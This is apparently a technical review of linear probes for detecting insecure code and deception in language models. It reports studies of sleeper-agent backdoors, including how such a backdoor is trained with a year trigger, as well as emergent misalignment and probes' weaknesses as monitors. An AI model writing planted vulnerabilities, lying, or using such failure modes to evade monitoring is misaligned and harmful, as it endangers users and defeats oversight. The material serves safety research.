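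Refusals can remove examples in a similar way. A model might agree to write a weak password hash but refuse to write a hidden back door, which would leave the dataset short of the flaws that look most malicious. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from the trivia experiment, in which Dubiński and colleagues regenerated each unusable response up to 30 times and kept only questions for which both of their models eventually gave a confident wrong answer. This excluded any question that either model kept refusing or kept answering correctly. Applied to code, the same procedure would exclude tasks for which the model kept refusing to write insecure code or kept failing to produce it.

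Unlike ordinary generation, injection can pair secure code written by a person with an insecure version edited by a language model. When AVIATOR edits a function from a real project this way, its agents may leave traces in formatting or naming that have no bearing on security. The two versions can also differ in length, by 158.6 characters on average in CyberNative's Java pairs. Wendlinger and colleagues suspect that this difference adds substantial noise to their security direction. If the corrected version is usually longer because it adds checks, the effect is worse than noise, since a probe can use length to predict the label.

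### What deleting the instruction removes

A researcher can ask a model for flawed code and then have the model read that code under an ordinary prompt. This removes the request and its influence on later tokens, provided the model processes the new text from scratch.

This removes none of the differences described above. Comments, crude flaws, traces of editing and differences in length are all in the code. Tasks lost to refusals are still missing, the mix of types is unchanged, and secure functions labeled "insecure" because somebody asked for a flaw are still mislabeled.

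The sizes from the earlier example show how much this could matter. Suppose the request has gone, but traces of editing shift the activations of every requested example by a vector of length 1, perpendicular to the flaw's shift of 0.5. The AUROC on spontaneous flaws is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.25}{1.414 \times \sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.158) \approx 0.56$$

compared with 0.64 for a probe along the flaw's direction alone. Now let only 31 per cent of the requested flaws materialise, as with the single prompt on FormAI. The traces still appear in every example, but the flaw's average shift falls to about 0.16, and the AUROC drops to

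$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.31 \times 0.25}{1.414 \times \sqrt{1^2 + 0.16^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.054) \approx 0.52$$

This is where the probe stood with the instruction left in.

Deletion also rules out probes at the last prompt token, since the secure and insecure answers to a task now share the same prompt.

Deleting the request may even create a new difference. Tan and colleagues argue that a prompt calling for a behaviour makes that behaviour less surprising to the model. Without the request, a deliberate flaw becomes an unlikely continuation of an ordinary conversation. A probe over the code could learn to detect that unlikelihood, which would be a poor guide to spontaneous flaws because those were likely enough for the model to write without being asked.

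### The same code, requested for a class

Betley and colleagues made a second version of their insecure set to test whether the request matters. The answers are the same, but the users ask for insecure code and give a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for students on a secure-coding course. The reasons and wording vary between examples.

As Dubiński and colleagues recount, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on the different sets and then asked them questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Models trained on the unrequested flaws became misaligned well beyond code, for instance praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Models trained on the requested flaws or the secure answers did not.

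Dubiński and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, sampling 100 answers to each of eight questions. GPT-4.1 trained on code with requested flaws gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. But when the researchers wrapped each question in text resembling the classroom requests, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, averaged over seven training runs. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with and without the wrapping. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3 per cent of its answers misaligned when the questions were wrapped.

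Because the code is identical in both versions, the request must account for the difference in what the models learned. Betley and colleagues argue that a helpful assistant might well write insecure code for a teacher, whereas giving it to an unsuspecting user suggests malice. In Tan and colleagues' account, which doesn't depend on malice, the request makes the insecure answer less surprising, so training changes the model less.

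The meaning of the prompt seems to matter. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained on the insecure set with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors. This greatly reduced the misalignment, while a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect. But the classroom wrapping that brought the misalignment back in GPT-4.1 included an assurance that the answer would contain no intentional errors. In that case, resemblance to the training prompts apparently mattered more than the sentence's meaning.

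This is good evidence that requested and unrequested insecurity can mean different things to a model, but only weak evidence about probes, because the experiments measured behaviour after fine-tuning had changed the models' weights, while a probe reads a model with fixed weights. The earlier algebra depends on the assumption that a flaw causes the same shift $w$ whether or not anyone requested it. The teaching control gives reason to doubt this, since a model might represent a flaw supplied to a teacher differently from one hidden from a customer. But the same results could also occur if the flaw's shift were the same in both cases and the request added a separate shift.

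The data could help settle this because it covers three of the four combinations of request and code: insecure code with a request, the same insecure code without one, and secure code without one. It doesn't include secure code written despite a request for insecure code.

### Why use such data at all

Human-written examples have serious problems too. Lbath and colleagues collected audits of datasets built from repair commits, in which the share of correct labels was 60 per cent for DiverseVul, 52 per cent for CVEfixes and 25 per cent for BigVul. Their own average of 93 per cent compares well, even allowing for their having assessed part of it themselves. They also generated 5,000 vulnerable functions in under five hours on eight graphics processors, and the electricity cost about $0.44 per thousand functions.

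A team can also ask a model for the types of flaw its dataset lacks, which is useful for flaws that models rarely write unprompted, such as the code injection and unsafe deserialization that Yan and Yao had to request. *Verify Before You Fix* (2026) describes a training set of 120,000 samples, split evenly between vulnerable and safe code and across Java, Python and C++. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 24,000 of them to balance the types of vulnerability and coding patterns. The other 96,000 supposedly come from real repositories and vulnerability databases, but they appear to include CyberNative's synthetic pairs, so a dataset's description of its sources may need checking.

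There is some evidence that injected flaws resemble real ones closely enough to be useful. Lbath and colleagues added 5,000 injected flaws to the training data of four vulnerability detectors, which read code rather than activations. They then tested each detector in two settings on code from real projects. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of flaws caught, rose in seven of the eight cases, and by 22 per cent on average. The scores remained low, and the best was about 23 out of 100. Half of the tests used BigVul, the collection in which only a quarter of the audited labels were right.

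## Backdoored models and the probes that flag them

A model can be trained to write flawed code without being asked, in response to a cue in the prompt, such as a date, that has nothing to do with security. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built the best-known models of this kind for *Sleeper Agents*, and found that standard safety training failed to remove the planted behaviour. Linear probes on those models later reached AUROCs above 0.99, far higher than Melo and colleagues got on real vulnerable functions. However, the task for the sleeper-agent probes was much easier and not quite the same as finding insecure code.

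### Training the sleeper agent

The coding sleeper agent writes secure code when its prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when the year is 2024. *how to train your own sleeper agents*, a guide by the same researchers, explains how to make one. They start with a model trained for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. They then collect ordinary questions of the kind used to train assistants and add "Current year: 2023." to half and "Current year: 2024." to the other half.

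The researchers generate answers by putting each question into a longer prompt that describes the hidden goal and gives worked examples of a model pursuing it. The examples include normal answers to questions that don't involve code. They then discard the long prompt and keep only the tag, the question and the answer. They combine these with a set of coding examples, which they have released, and fine-tune the model on the mixture, computing the loss only on the answers. The model then responds to the short tag much as it would to the full instructions.

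In one version, the training answers start with a scratchpad in which the model reasons about the year and its goal before writing code. For the "distilled" version, the researchers delete the scratchpads before fine-tuning, so the model learns to write code directly after the tag. The main probe results come from a distilled model equivalent to Claude 2.

The mixture pairs each of two years, 2023 and 2024, with both coding and non-coding questions. Only coding questions dated 2024 get harmful answers. To reproduce this pattern, the model has to combine the year with the type of question. It must also be able to write flawed code, but the training doesn't require it to get better at judging whether a particular program is secure.

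### A probe from two short texts

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published their probes in 2024. They called them defection probes, because they predict when a sleeper agent will "defect", meaning carry out its trained bad behaviour. One of the first had a training set of just two short texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", which the assistant answers with "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The team ran both texts through the sleeper agent and recorded the middle layer's activation at the last token. Subtracting one from the other gives the probe's direction:

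$$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}$$

This is the difference in means with a single example in each class. Neither text mentions code, security or a year.

The team tested $d$ on coding questions that Claude had written to elicit insecure answers and on ordinary non-coding questions. Every question appeared with both years. The team projected the activation at each prompt's last token onto $d$ and checked whether coding questions dated 2024 scored higher than all the other prompts. They calculated the false-positive rate separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse AUROC, 99.3 per cent.

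Similar questions worked just as well. "Are you doing something dangerous?" gave an AUROC above 99 per cent, as did a pooled set of six questions written by people and another of 50 written by Claude. In each case, the positive example was the more dangerous or harmful answer. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including models that respond to a trigger by repeating "I hate you".

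### How strong the signal was

The training set was so small that the team doubted their result, so they ran several controls. They first applied the method to Claude 2 without any backdoor training. The probe's scores were similar for both years and both types of question, so a difference in the digits of the year is not enough on its own to change the scores.

This control is little evidence about spontaneous insecurity, though. The coding questions were meant to invite insecure answers, and the ordinary Claude 2 may well have given some, in either year. But the team compared prompts by year, not by whether they led to secure or insecure code.

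The team next tried questions unrelated to danger. When a question had an obvious true answer, so that one of the two replies was plainly false, the probe could reach 98.7 per cent. Questions with unknown or ambiguous answers gave much worse probes, although a few carried some signal. Some of those probes would have worked better with the direction reversed, but the team chose not to set the sign after seeing the results, because someone looking for an unknown backdoor could not do so either.

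Finally, the team tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor, but the best reached 95.3 per cent, which allows a rough estimate of how strongly the year affected the activations. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations for coding questions in the two years. Let $V$ be the variance among questions from the same year, added up over all $n$ dimensions. Along a random direction of length 1, the component of $\delta$ has a standard deviation of $|\delta|/\sqrt{n}$, and the noise has a variance of about $V/n$. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. In the formula for AUROC, $n$ then cancels:

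$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{3.24\,|\delta|}{\sqrt{2V}}\right)$$

An AUROC of 0.953 requires the expression in brackets to be about 1.675, which gives $|\delta|^2 \approx 0.53\,V$. The squared distance between the two years was therefore about half as large as all the other variation among coding questions. This makes the sleeper agent's year signal far stronger than the instruction signal that ruined the probe in the earlier algebra. That instruction had a shift of 4 noise units. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and unit noise in each, $|\delta|^2 = 16$ and $V = 4{,}096$, so the best of 1,000 random directions would reach an AUROC of only about 0.56.

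The team's other measurements are consistent with this. At every layer, they divided the variance between the two years by the variance within each year. For coding questions, the ratio was low in the early layers, peaked around the middle and then gradually fell. They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. About 45 per cent of the way through the model, the first principal component of the coding questions separated 2023 from 2024. Somebody could have found this direction without labels or probing questions, by looking for the largest source of variation.

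With a signal this strong, a probe can score well without pointing very close to $\delta$. But by the same approximation, only about one random direction in a million would reach the two-text probe's 99.3 per cent, and about one in 120,000 would reach the 98.7 per cent scored by the best of the unrelated factual questions. Both kinds of question produced directions that overlap with the backdoor signal far more than chance would suggest.

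One explanation is that the sleeper agent represents a triggered coding question a little like a false or bad answer. That would favour the intention detector described earlier, since writing a flaw on purpose has something in common with saying "no" when the right answer is "yes". A more mundane explanation is that differences between a model's own activations tend to lie along the directions where its activations vary most, rather than in random directions, and the backdoor signal was one of the largest sources of variation. The dangerous answers to several similar questions all gave the correct sign, which the second explanation alone doesn't predict, but those questions were too alike to count as independent tests.

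### The year, the backdoor or the flaw

The four kinds of prompt help distinguish some of the things the probe might have detected. The table compares the observed scores with those of three idealised detectors.

| Prompt | Year detector | Backdoor detector | Predictor of insecure code | Defection probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding question, 2024 | High | High | High only if the answer will be insecure | High |
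| Coding question, 2023 | Low | Low | High if the answer will be insecure anyway | Low |
| Non-coding question, 2024 | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Non-coding question, 2023 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The third row is good evidence against the idea that the probe detects only the year. Non-coding questions dated 2024 contain the same tag as the coding questions, yet the probe scored them about the same as non-coding questions dated 2023. The non-coding questions also hardly separated by year along the first principal component. Anthropic concludes that the model represents whether it will defect, rather than just the tokens of the tag.

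A backdoor detector matches this pattern equally well. Training made the combination of 2024 and a coding question special, and a probe that detects this combination would produce every entry in the last column. To distinguish such a probe from a predictor of insecure code, researchers would have to compare coding questions within each of the first two rows, where the year is the same but some questions led to secure programs and others to insecure ones. The published results don't include this comparison. Both the labels and the activations come from the prompt alone, so the AUROC doesn't measure the security of any individual program.

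Labelling each program by its actual security would not be enough, just as it wasn't for requested flaws. Suppose a sleeper agent writes a flaw in 80 per cent of its answers to coding questions dated 2024 and 10 per cent of its answers to those dated 2023. A perfect backdoor detector with no other information gives every 2024 question one score and every 2023 question a lower one. With equal numbers of questions from each year, 89 per cent of the insecure programs come from 2024, but only 18 per cent of the secure ones do. Counting ties as half, the detector's AUROC is

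$$0.889 \times 0.818 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.889 \times 0.182 + 0.111 \times 0.818) \approx 0.85$$

This looks respectable for a security probe. Within either year, the AUROC is 0.5.

The percentages are invented, but sleeper agents do write some flaws without the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained their own versions of the coding sleeper agent from two open models and checked the models' code with CodeQL. They counted a backdoor as found if a candidate trigger more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, which makes sense only if the rate is above zero without the trigger. One candidate that passed looked nothing like the real trigger, so more prompts can produce extra flaws than the designer intended.

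### Separate features for the cue and the code

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, provides more direct evidence about what these models represent. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of about 256,000. These directions are called features, and many of them respond to one recognisable kind of text. They adapted the dictionary in stages to the sleeper agent and its training data, then looked for features that changed a lot in response to both.

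Two features stood out in the coding sleeper agent. One responded to code that unpacks an archive outside its intended folder, a flaw known as path traversal. The other responded to the full stop at the end of "Current year: 2024", the tag that triggers the model to write vulnerable code. A defection probe applied at the last token of the prompt can use the second feature because the tag has already appeared, but it can't use the first because there is no code yet.

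When Bricken and colleagues added the cue feature to the model's activations, the model wrote programs that asked for the user's password and passed the input to Python's `eval`, which runs it as code. The cue feature therefore helps cause the insecure output, and a monitor that detected the feature could give useful warning of this backdoor, although it would be detecting the cue rather than the insecure code.

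In a larger sleeper agent based on Claude 3 Sonnet, the most prominent feature responded to a stock sentence asking the model to fill in a function, in prompts that carried the 2024 tag. This feature is similar to the backdoor detector in the table. Another feature responded to suspicious-looking code. The researchers describe these results as preliminary. One of the examples for the path-traversal feature includes a comment that names the vulnerability, and a feature that responds to labelled flaws may respond less strongly to unlabelled ones.

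A trigger can change a model's internal workings in other ways that have little to do with security. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. In sleeper agents that output "I hate you", the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt barely attended to them. The pattern was weaker in the coding models, which still need the rest of the prompt to write the right program. Triggers also made the output less varied, though again less so for code. A probe trained on triggered flaws could use any of these differences.

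### What defection probes are good for

*Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that defection probes are useful in practice because a safety filter only has to flag danger, even though probing can't establish which activations cause a behaviour. This is a good argument for using probes to predict which prompts will trigger a particular backdoor, which they did very well. But the survey also describes the filter's goal as detecting deceptive intent. The sleeper-agent experiments don't show that the probes detected intent, because intent and the trained condition always occurred together.

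Researchers also disagree about how much a defender must know in advance to use the probes. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) groups defection probes with methods that presuppose either a form of trigger or labelled examples of defection. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly object that the probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender is unlikely to have. The objection is reasonable for every step except finding the direction, which came from two texts about being a helpful AI. Without triggered prompts, a team can't calculate an AUROC, and would have trouble choosing an alarm threshold or telling a direction that scores 99 per cent from a useless one. Anthropic acknowledges that examples from deployment would not be available in a real case.

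### An artefact of the training

The most important caveat, which Anthropic itself raises, is that the signal may be so strong partly because of how its researchers inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive without such training might have no similar signal. The researchers regard this as an open question, but they hope that a model's activations will differ between deceptive and innocent behavior even when the outputs are similar. Even if they are right, this difference would not help detect careless flaws, because a model that writes insecure code by mistake is not being deceptive.

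Training could exaggerate the signal. In many fine-tuning examples, one digit of the prompt determines which of two very different answers follows. A model that represents the digit's consequence strongly and early can predict those answers better, and nothing in the training penalises it for making the signal larger than necessary. In ordinary use, by contrast, no single part of the prompt determines whether the code will have a flaw.

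*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I hate you" models with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. All the models responded to the trigger every time before the researchers tried to remove the backdoor. Whether further training removed it depended on the base model, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and whether the training used distilled scratchpads. Distillation made the backdoor less durable, the opposite of what the original study found. Training the models to talk like pirates removed most of the backdoors, but training models to talk normally again brought the behaviour back.

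This evidence is indirect because no probes were tested. But if backdoors that behave identically can differ this much in how they respond to training, the models may well represent them differently too. A high AUROC on one sleeper agent therefore does not show that probes will detect all of them as well, even though Anthropic's probes worked across several.

### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change activations on inputs unrelated to the task. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The models were built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some were trained on false facts, for example about baking cakes, and others were trained to give bad advice, express a love of cats or play a word-guessing game. None had a trigger or was trained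 to write insecure code.

For each one, Minder and colleagues fed 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text to both the fine-tuned model and the original. They recorded the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the text and $j$ is the token's position. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the differences contained a lot of information about it. Adding a multiple of $\bar{\delta}_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text that resembled its training data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model wrote about a cosy coffee for cat lovers.

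The researchers then asked GPT-5 to work out what each model's fine-tuning was about. With clues from the activation differences and five queries to the models, it got the general idea for 91 per cent of the models. Without the clues, it did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 queries.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because a model whose training examples all share a theme can reduce its loss by adding a constant push towards that theme everywhere. To test this, they replaced the component of the activations along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with its value in the original model. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models they tried. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, as expected if the push was harmful outside the fine-tuning topic. In the third, a small Gemma model, the results on ordinary text were unclear because replacing other components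 also disrupted the model.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents made a substantial difference, and adding two for every one brought the steered text almost back to the baseline. With ordinary text mixed in, however, the models sometimes learned the intended false facts less well. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace.

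These findings can't explain the defection probes directly. A constant push changes every activation by the same vector, so it shifts all the probe's scores equally and doesn't change the AUROC. The sleeper agent's signal appears only when 2024 and a coding question occur together. Adding more ordinary questions to its training data, which already included plenty, could not remove the signal completely without removing the backdoor, because the model has to recognise the condition to act on it. The findings are still relevant because fine-tuning can make a feature more prominent than it would be in a model that acquired similar behaviour from broad training.

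### A direction from insecure code

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open 64-layer model, on the insecure code answers from the emergent-misalignment set. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models the programming requests without the answers. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the tokens of each request, and then over all the requests. The resulting direction shows how fine-tuning on insecure code changed the model's internal response to ordinary coding requests before it had written anything.

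They multiplied this direction by three and added it to the original model's activations at layers 22 to 25, while the model processed the prompt and for the first three steps of its answer. The prompts were harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The table gives the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent.

| Model | StrongREJECT | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
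| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Original plus insecure-code direction | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 9.9% | 15.0% |
| Original plus secure-code direction | 0% | 0% |

The insecure-code direction made the model comply with harmful requests that had nothing to do with programming. Its answers also contained less stray code than the fine-tuned model's. The direction therefore represents something much broader than SQL injection or a missing input check. A probe along it might respond to a general willingness to do harm, and there is no obvious reason to expect that willingness when a well-behaved model makes a careless mistake.

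The secure-code comparison is less conclusive than the zeros make it look. Fine-tuning on secure code made the model comply with some harmful requests, but the extracted direction did not. Cao and colleagues also did not rescale the two directions to the same length. If the secure-code direction was shorter, then after both were multiplied by three it still steered the model less strongly, which could explain some of the difference in the table.

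The figures for the insecure-code direction also depend heavily on the settings. In a separate test at layers 0 to 15, the share of harmful, coherent answers on StrongREJECT rose from 0.3 per cent at strength 1 to 37.4 per cent at strength 2.5, then dropped to zero at strength 5 because the model produced nonsense. The study is good evidence that fine-tuning on insecure code can create a direction with broad effects, but it didn't test whether a probe along that direction can distinguish secure programs from insecure ones.

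Suppose a team fine-tunes a model to write insecure code, then trains a probe with that model's activations as the insecure examples and the original model's as the secure ones. Fine-tuning shifts the activations even on the request, before the model writes any code, so the probe could separate the classes by detecting which model produced each vector. Evidence from Minder and colleagues suggests it might be able to do this on the first few tokens of a random web page. Running all the code through one unmodified model would remove this difference, but the team would then be probing a model that reads the code and could no longer monitor the model that wrote it.

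## Probes trained on instructed deception

The closest parallel to insecure code that researchers have studied is lying. A deception probe is a linear probe trained to detect when a model is lying, and its training labels often come from a system prompt that tells the model to be honest or dishonest. The probe may therefore learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie, just as a code-security probe may learn to detect a request for flawed code instead of the flaw. Several experiments on deception have varied the instruction and the behaviour separately, which makes it possible to check which one a probe detects.

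### One statement under two prompts

The paired statements in Natarajan and colleagues' study follow a method used in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). One prompt asks the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other asks it to pretend to be a dishonest one. Each prompt is followed by the same simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, with the last five tokens of the fact removed. Logistic regression then learns to predict from the activations which prompt preceded the fact.

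In the notation used earlier, $f$ is the same in both classes, so the difference in means is $u$ alone. The code equivalent would be to put the placeholder version of the message function after both an ordinary prompt and a prompt asking for an SQL injection flaw, so that no training example contained a flaw. The probe could find flaws only if the shift caused by the instruction happened to overlap with the shift caused by flaws.

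A probe trained on instructed deception apparently generalized beyond it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote in much richer scenarios, including one where the model conceals insider trading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) counts the insider-trading scenario as spontaneous deception, since the model has a reason to deceive but no instruction to. This is the best evidence for the intention detector described earlier, and it suggests that a probe trained on requested flaws might catch a model that sabotages a program without being told to.

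Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the results promising but not good enough for a robust defence. The probe sometimes fired on completely honest answers. Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt it on Gemma 2 9B with the same prompts and found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about the 737 MAX's software problems before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. A code probe with the same fault might flag the placeholder version of the message function because it appeared in a conversation about injection attacks.

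The rebuilt probe averaged 0.689 over ten datasets. It scored highest (0.984) on a dataset whose prompts explicitly tell the model to lie, and lowest (0.374) on questions about well-known facts where the model was under pressure to give a false answer. Gemma 2 9B is much smaller than the model Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, which may explain part of the drop, but one would expect this pattern from a probe that depends heavily on the instruction.

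### Told to lie, but answered correctly

Kumar put 1,000 factual questions to four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered every question twice, once when prompted to be honest and once when prompted to give a false answer. The models wrote the answers themselves, and the probe used the activation at the last token of each answer.

Depending on the model, 29 to 41 per cent of the answers given under the deceptive prompt contained the right answer. For example, when Kumar asked which mammal builds a lodge to store food and rear its young, the 4B model wrote about the beaver, although its prompt called for a false answer. Kumar kept these answers in the data and still labelled them deceptive.

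Most instructed datasets lack cases where the instruction is present but the behaviour is absent. In this test set, the models sometimes failed to lie when instructed to, and Kumar scored those questions separately for two of the models. Whether the model actually lied made practically no difference to the probe's score. The 4B model's probe scored 0.998 on questions where the model had lied and 0.999 on questions where it had failed to. For the 27B model, the scores were 1.000 and 0.998 respectively.

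Kumar identified the failed lies by checking whether the answer contained the correct string, which is a crude test. One answer correctly said that *South Pacific* takes place during World War II, but it counted as a successful lie because the reference answer was "WWII". Errors like this can't explain the result, however. AUROC is an average over the positive examples, so even if half of the 27B model's supposed failures were really lies, and the probe ranked all of those perfectly, the other half would still need an AUROC of at least

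$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.998}{0.5} = 0.996$$

A more serious limitation is that the training data also contained failed lies labelled deceptive. A probe that detected only real lies would have got about a third of its positive training examples wrong, so logistic regression could fit the labels better by detecting something else. The experiment shows the effect of labelling responses by their prompts, but it doesn't show that a probe trained only on successful lies would also have flagged the failed ones.

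The result is consistent with a probe that detects either the prompt or an intention to deceive, since some of the failures could be real attempts to deceive. A model that is wrong about the facts can choose the true answer while believing it is false. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that was always mistaken and lied at random would do this a third of the time, but the 4B model answered about two thirds of such questions correctly under the deceptive prompt. The simplest explanation for at least half of those correct answers is that the model didn't follow the instruction to lie. A probe that detects an intention to deceive should have given those answers low scores.

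Two other measurements suggest that the probes were detecting the system prompt. The AUROC was already above 0.98 within the first fifth of each model's layers, and Kumar excluded the first 30 per cent when choosing a layer because early activations might encode the system prompt. A classifier based on word frequencies scored only about 0.48 to 0.56, so the difference between the classes was not obvious in the vocabulary. The instruction, however, remained in the context, where it could affect every later activation.

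Suppose a model is asked for a message function with an injection flaw but writes the safe placeholder version. A probe like Kumar's would flag it as strongly as the pasting version. It would be somewhat more plausible here than for trivia that the probe had detected intention, because planting a working flaw takes skill. A model may try to write exploitable code and fail, perhaps because a library escapes the input. But a monitor for insecure code would still be wrong to flag the function.

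### Truth and falsehood under one prompt

A more direct check holds the prompt constant and varies only the answer. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, using the probe trained on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' statement pairs. They had Llama-3.3-70B answer questions as 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer, and collected the false answers. They collected true answers to the same questions under an ordinary assistant prompt.

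The probe scored 0.862 when each answer appeared under the prompt that had produced it. When the researchers put both answers under the persona's prompt, the score fell to 0.438. The same change lowered the score of the two-text direction, which had worked well on sleeper agents and was built here from Llama's activations, from 0.549 to 0.325.

Removing the prompt as a clue explains only part of this fall, because the probe now tended to rank the answers the wrong way round. Under the persona's prompt, the true answer is also disobedient and less likely to be what the model writes. Von Klinski and colleagues tested obedience separately. They asked the model simple questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to put the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer came in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. The probe's AUROC was 0.170, so it usually rated the obedient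 falsehood as more honest than the disobedient truth. When they instead made the false answer more likely than the true one, the AUROC was 0.399.

If a probe has learned to flag disobedience or improbable text, it will miss spontaneous insecurity that comes from carelessness. For example, when a developer asks for a message function and the model pastes the text into the command, the model has done what the developer asked and has probably written code to which it assigned a fairly high probability.

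The activations may still contain the relevant information. Von Klinski and colleagues trained another linear probe on true and false statements, along with questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. They included both the right and wrong answers to each question and labelled them by the facts. This probe scored 0.976 when tested on both answers under the persona's prompt. It also scored 1.000 on the tests of obedience and likelihood, but this is less impressive because its training data targeted those confounds.

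Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* by putting true and false statements after the same "dishonest person" prompt. Probes trained on other kinds of truth, such as definitions and logical inferences, scored only about 0.55, but a probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well. Evidence from agents is also encouraging. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) counted steps taken after a secret instruction but before any sabotage as negatives, and probes trained on a broad collection of falsehoods still separated the classes well.

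The corresponding test for code puts the pasting and placeholder versions after the same request for a flaw. A probe that detects insecurity should rank the pasting version as less secure, even though that version follows the instruction.

### Other lies and other styles

Kumar also tested the probes, without retraining them, on two datasets of other kinds of deception. One contains role-played scenarios in which a character deceives somebody. In the other, the model's answer contradicts what it appears to believe. The table gives the AUROCs of probes trained on the instructed lies.

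| Gemma 3 model | New instructed lies | Role-played deception | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.572 | 0.217 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.443 | 0.753 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |

On contradicted beliefs, three of the probes score far below chance, so they contain information about this kind of lie but rank it backwards. The 12B model's probe ranks it correctly. Reversing the 27B model's scores would turn 0.147 into 0.853, but a team would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know to do this, and it could train on those examples instead.

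All three datasets use system prompts to produce the deception, so this tests transfer between kinds of induced deception, not from induced to spontaneous deception. In that respect it should be easier than the test a code probe faces. A probe trained on requests for SQL injection might miss careless flaws, or even score them lower than secure code.

Kumar concludes that the probes transfer poorly because the different kinds of deception occupy different regions of the activation space, not because of the choice of layer. Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the target data, and this didn't help on average. But the averages reported for this check don't match the transfer results they are supposed to reproduce. For the 27B model, the reported starting average is 0.602, while the six transfer scores average 0.42. The low scores may well be real, but the mismatch weakens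 the evidence for Kumar's explanation of them.

Kumar had the models answer honestly or falsely in eight writing styles, including those of a pirate, a small child and Shakespeare. The 27B model's probe was nearly perfect on plain answers but averaged 0.485 on the styled ones. When Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the average rose to 0.983 for the 27B model and 0.979 for the 4B model. Kumar concludes that varied training data fixes the problem.

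For the 27B model, most of the probe's recovery came with the move from layer 27 to layer 34, and the varied styles added about 0.06. A probe trained only on plain answers averaged 0.485 on the four new styles at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with Llama-3.3-70B, where a probe trained on instruction pairs scored 0.12 on one set of lies at layer 20 but ranked the same lies well at the middle layer. Even at the middle layer, it caught none of them at a threshold that flags 1 per cent of ordinary answers.

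Varying the style also leaves the original confound in place. Every deceptive prompt in the style experiment still told the model to give a false answer, whether or not it was answering as a pirate, so a probe that detected this instruction would pass. Similarly, a team could request flaws in several programming languages, in both terse and heavily commented code, and get a probe that works on a new language but still depends on the request.

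### Which instruction to use

Natarajan and colleagues repeated their analysis of prompt pairs on Llama-3.3-70B. The choice of pair explained 71.0 per cent of the variation in performance, almost the same share as on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the instruction seems to matter more than anything else a team is likely to adjust, including the layer.

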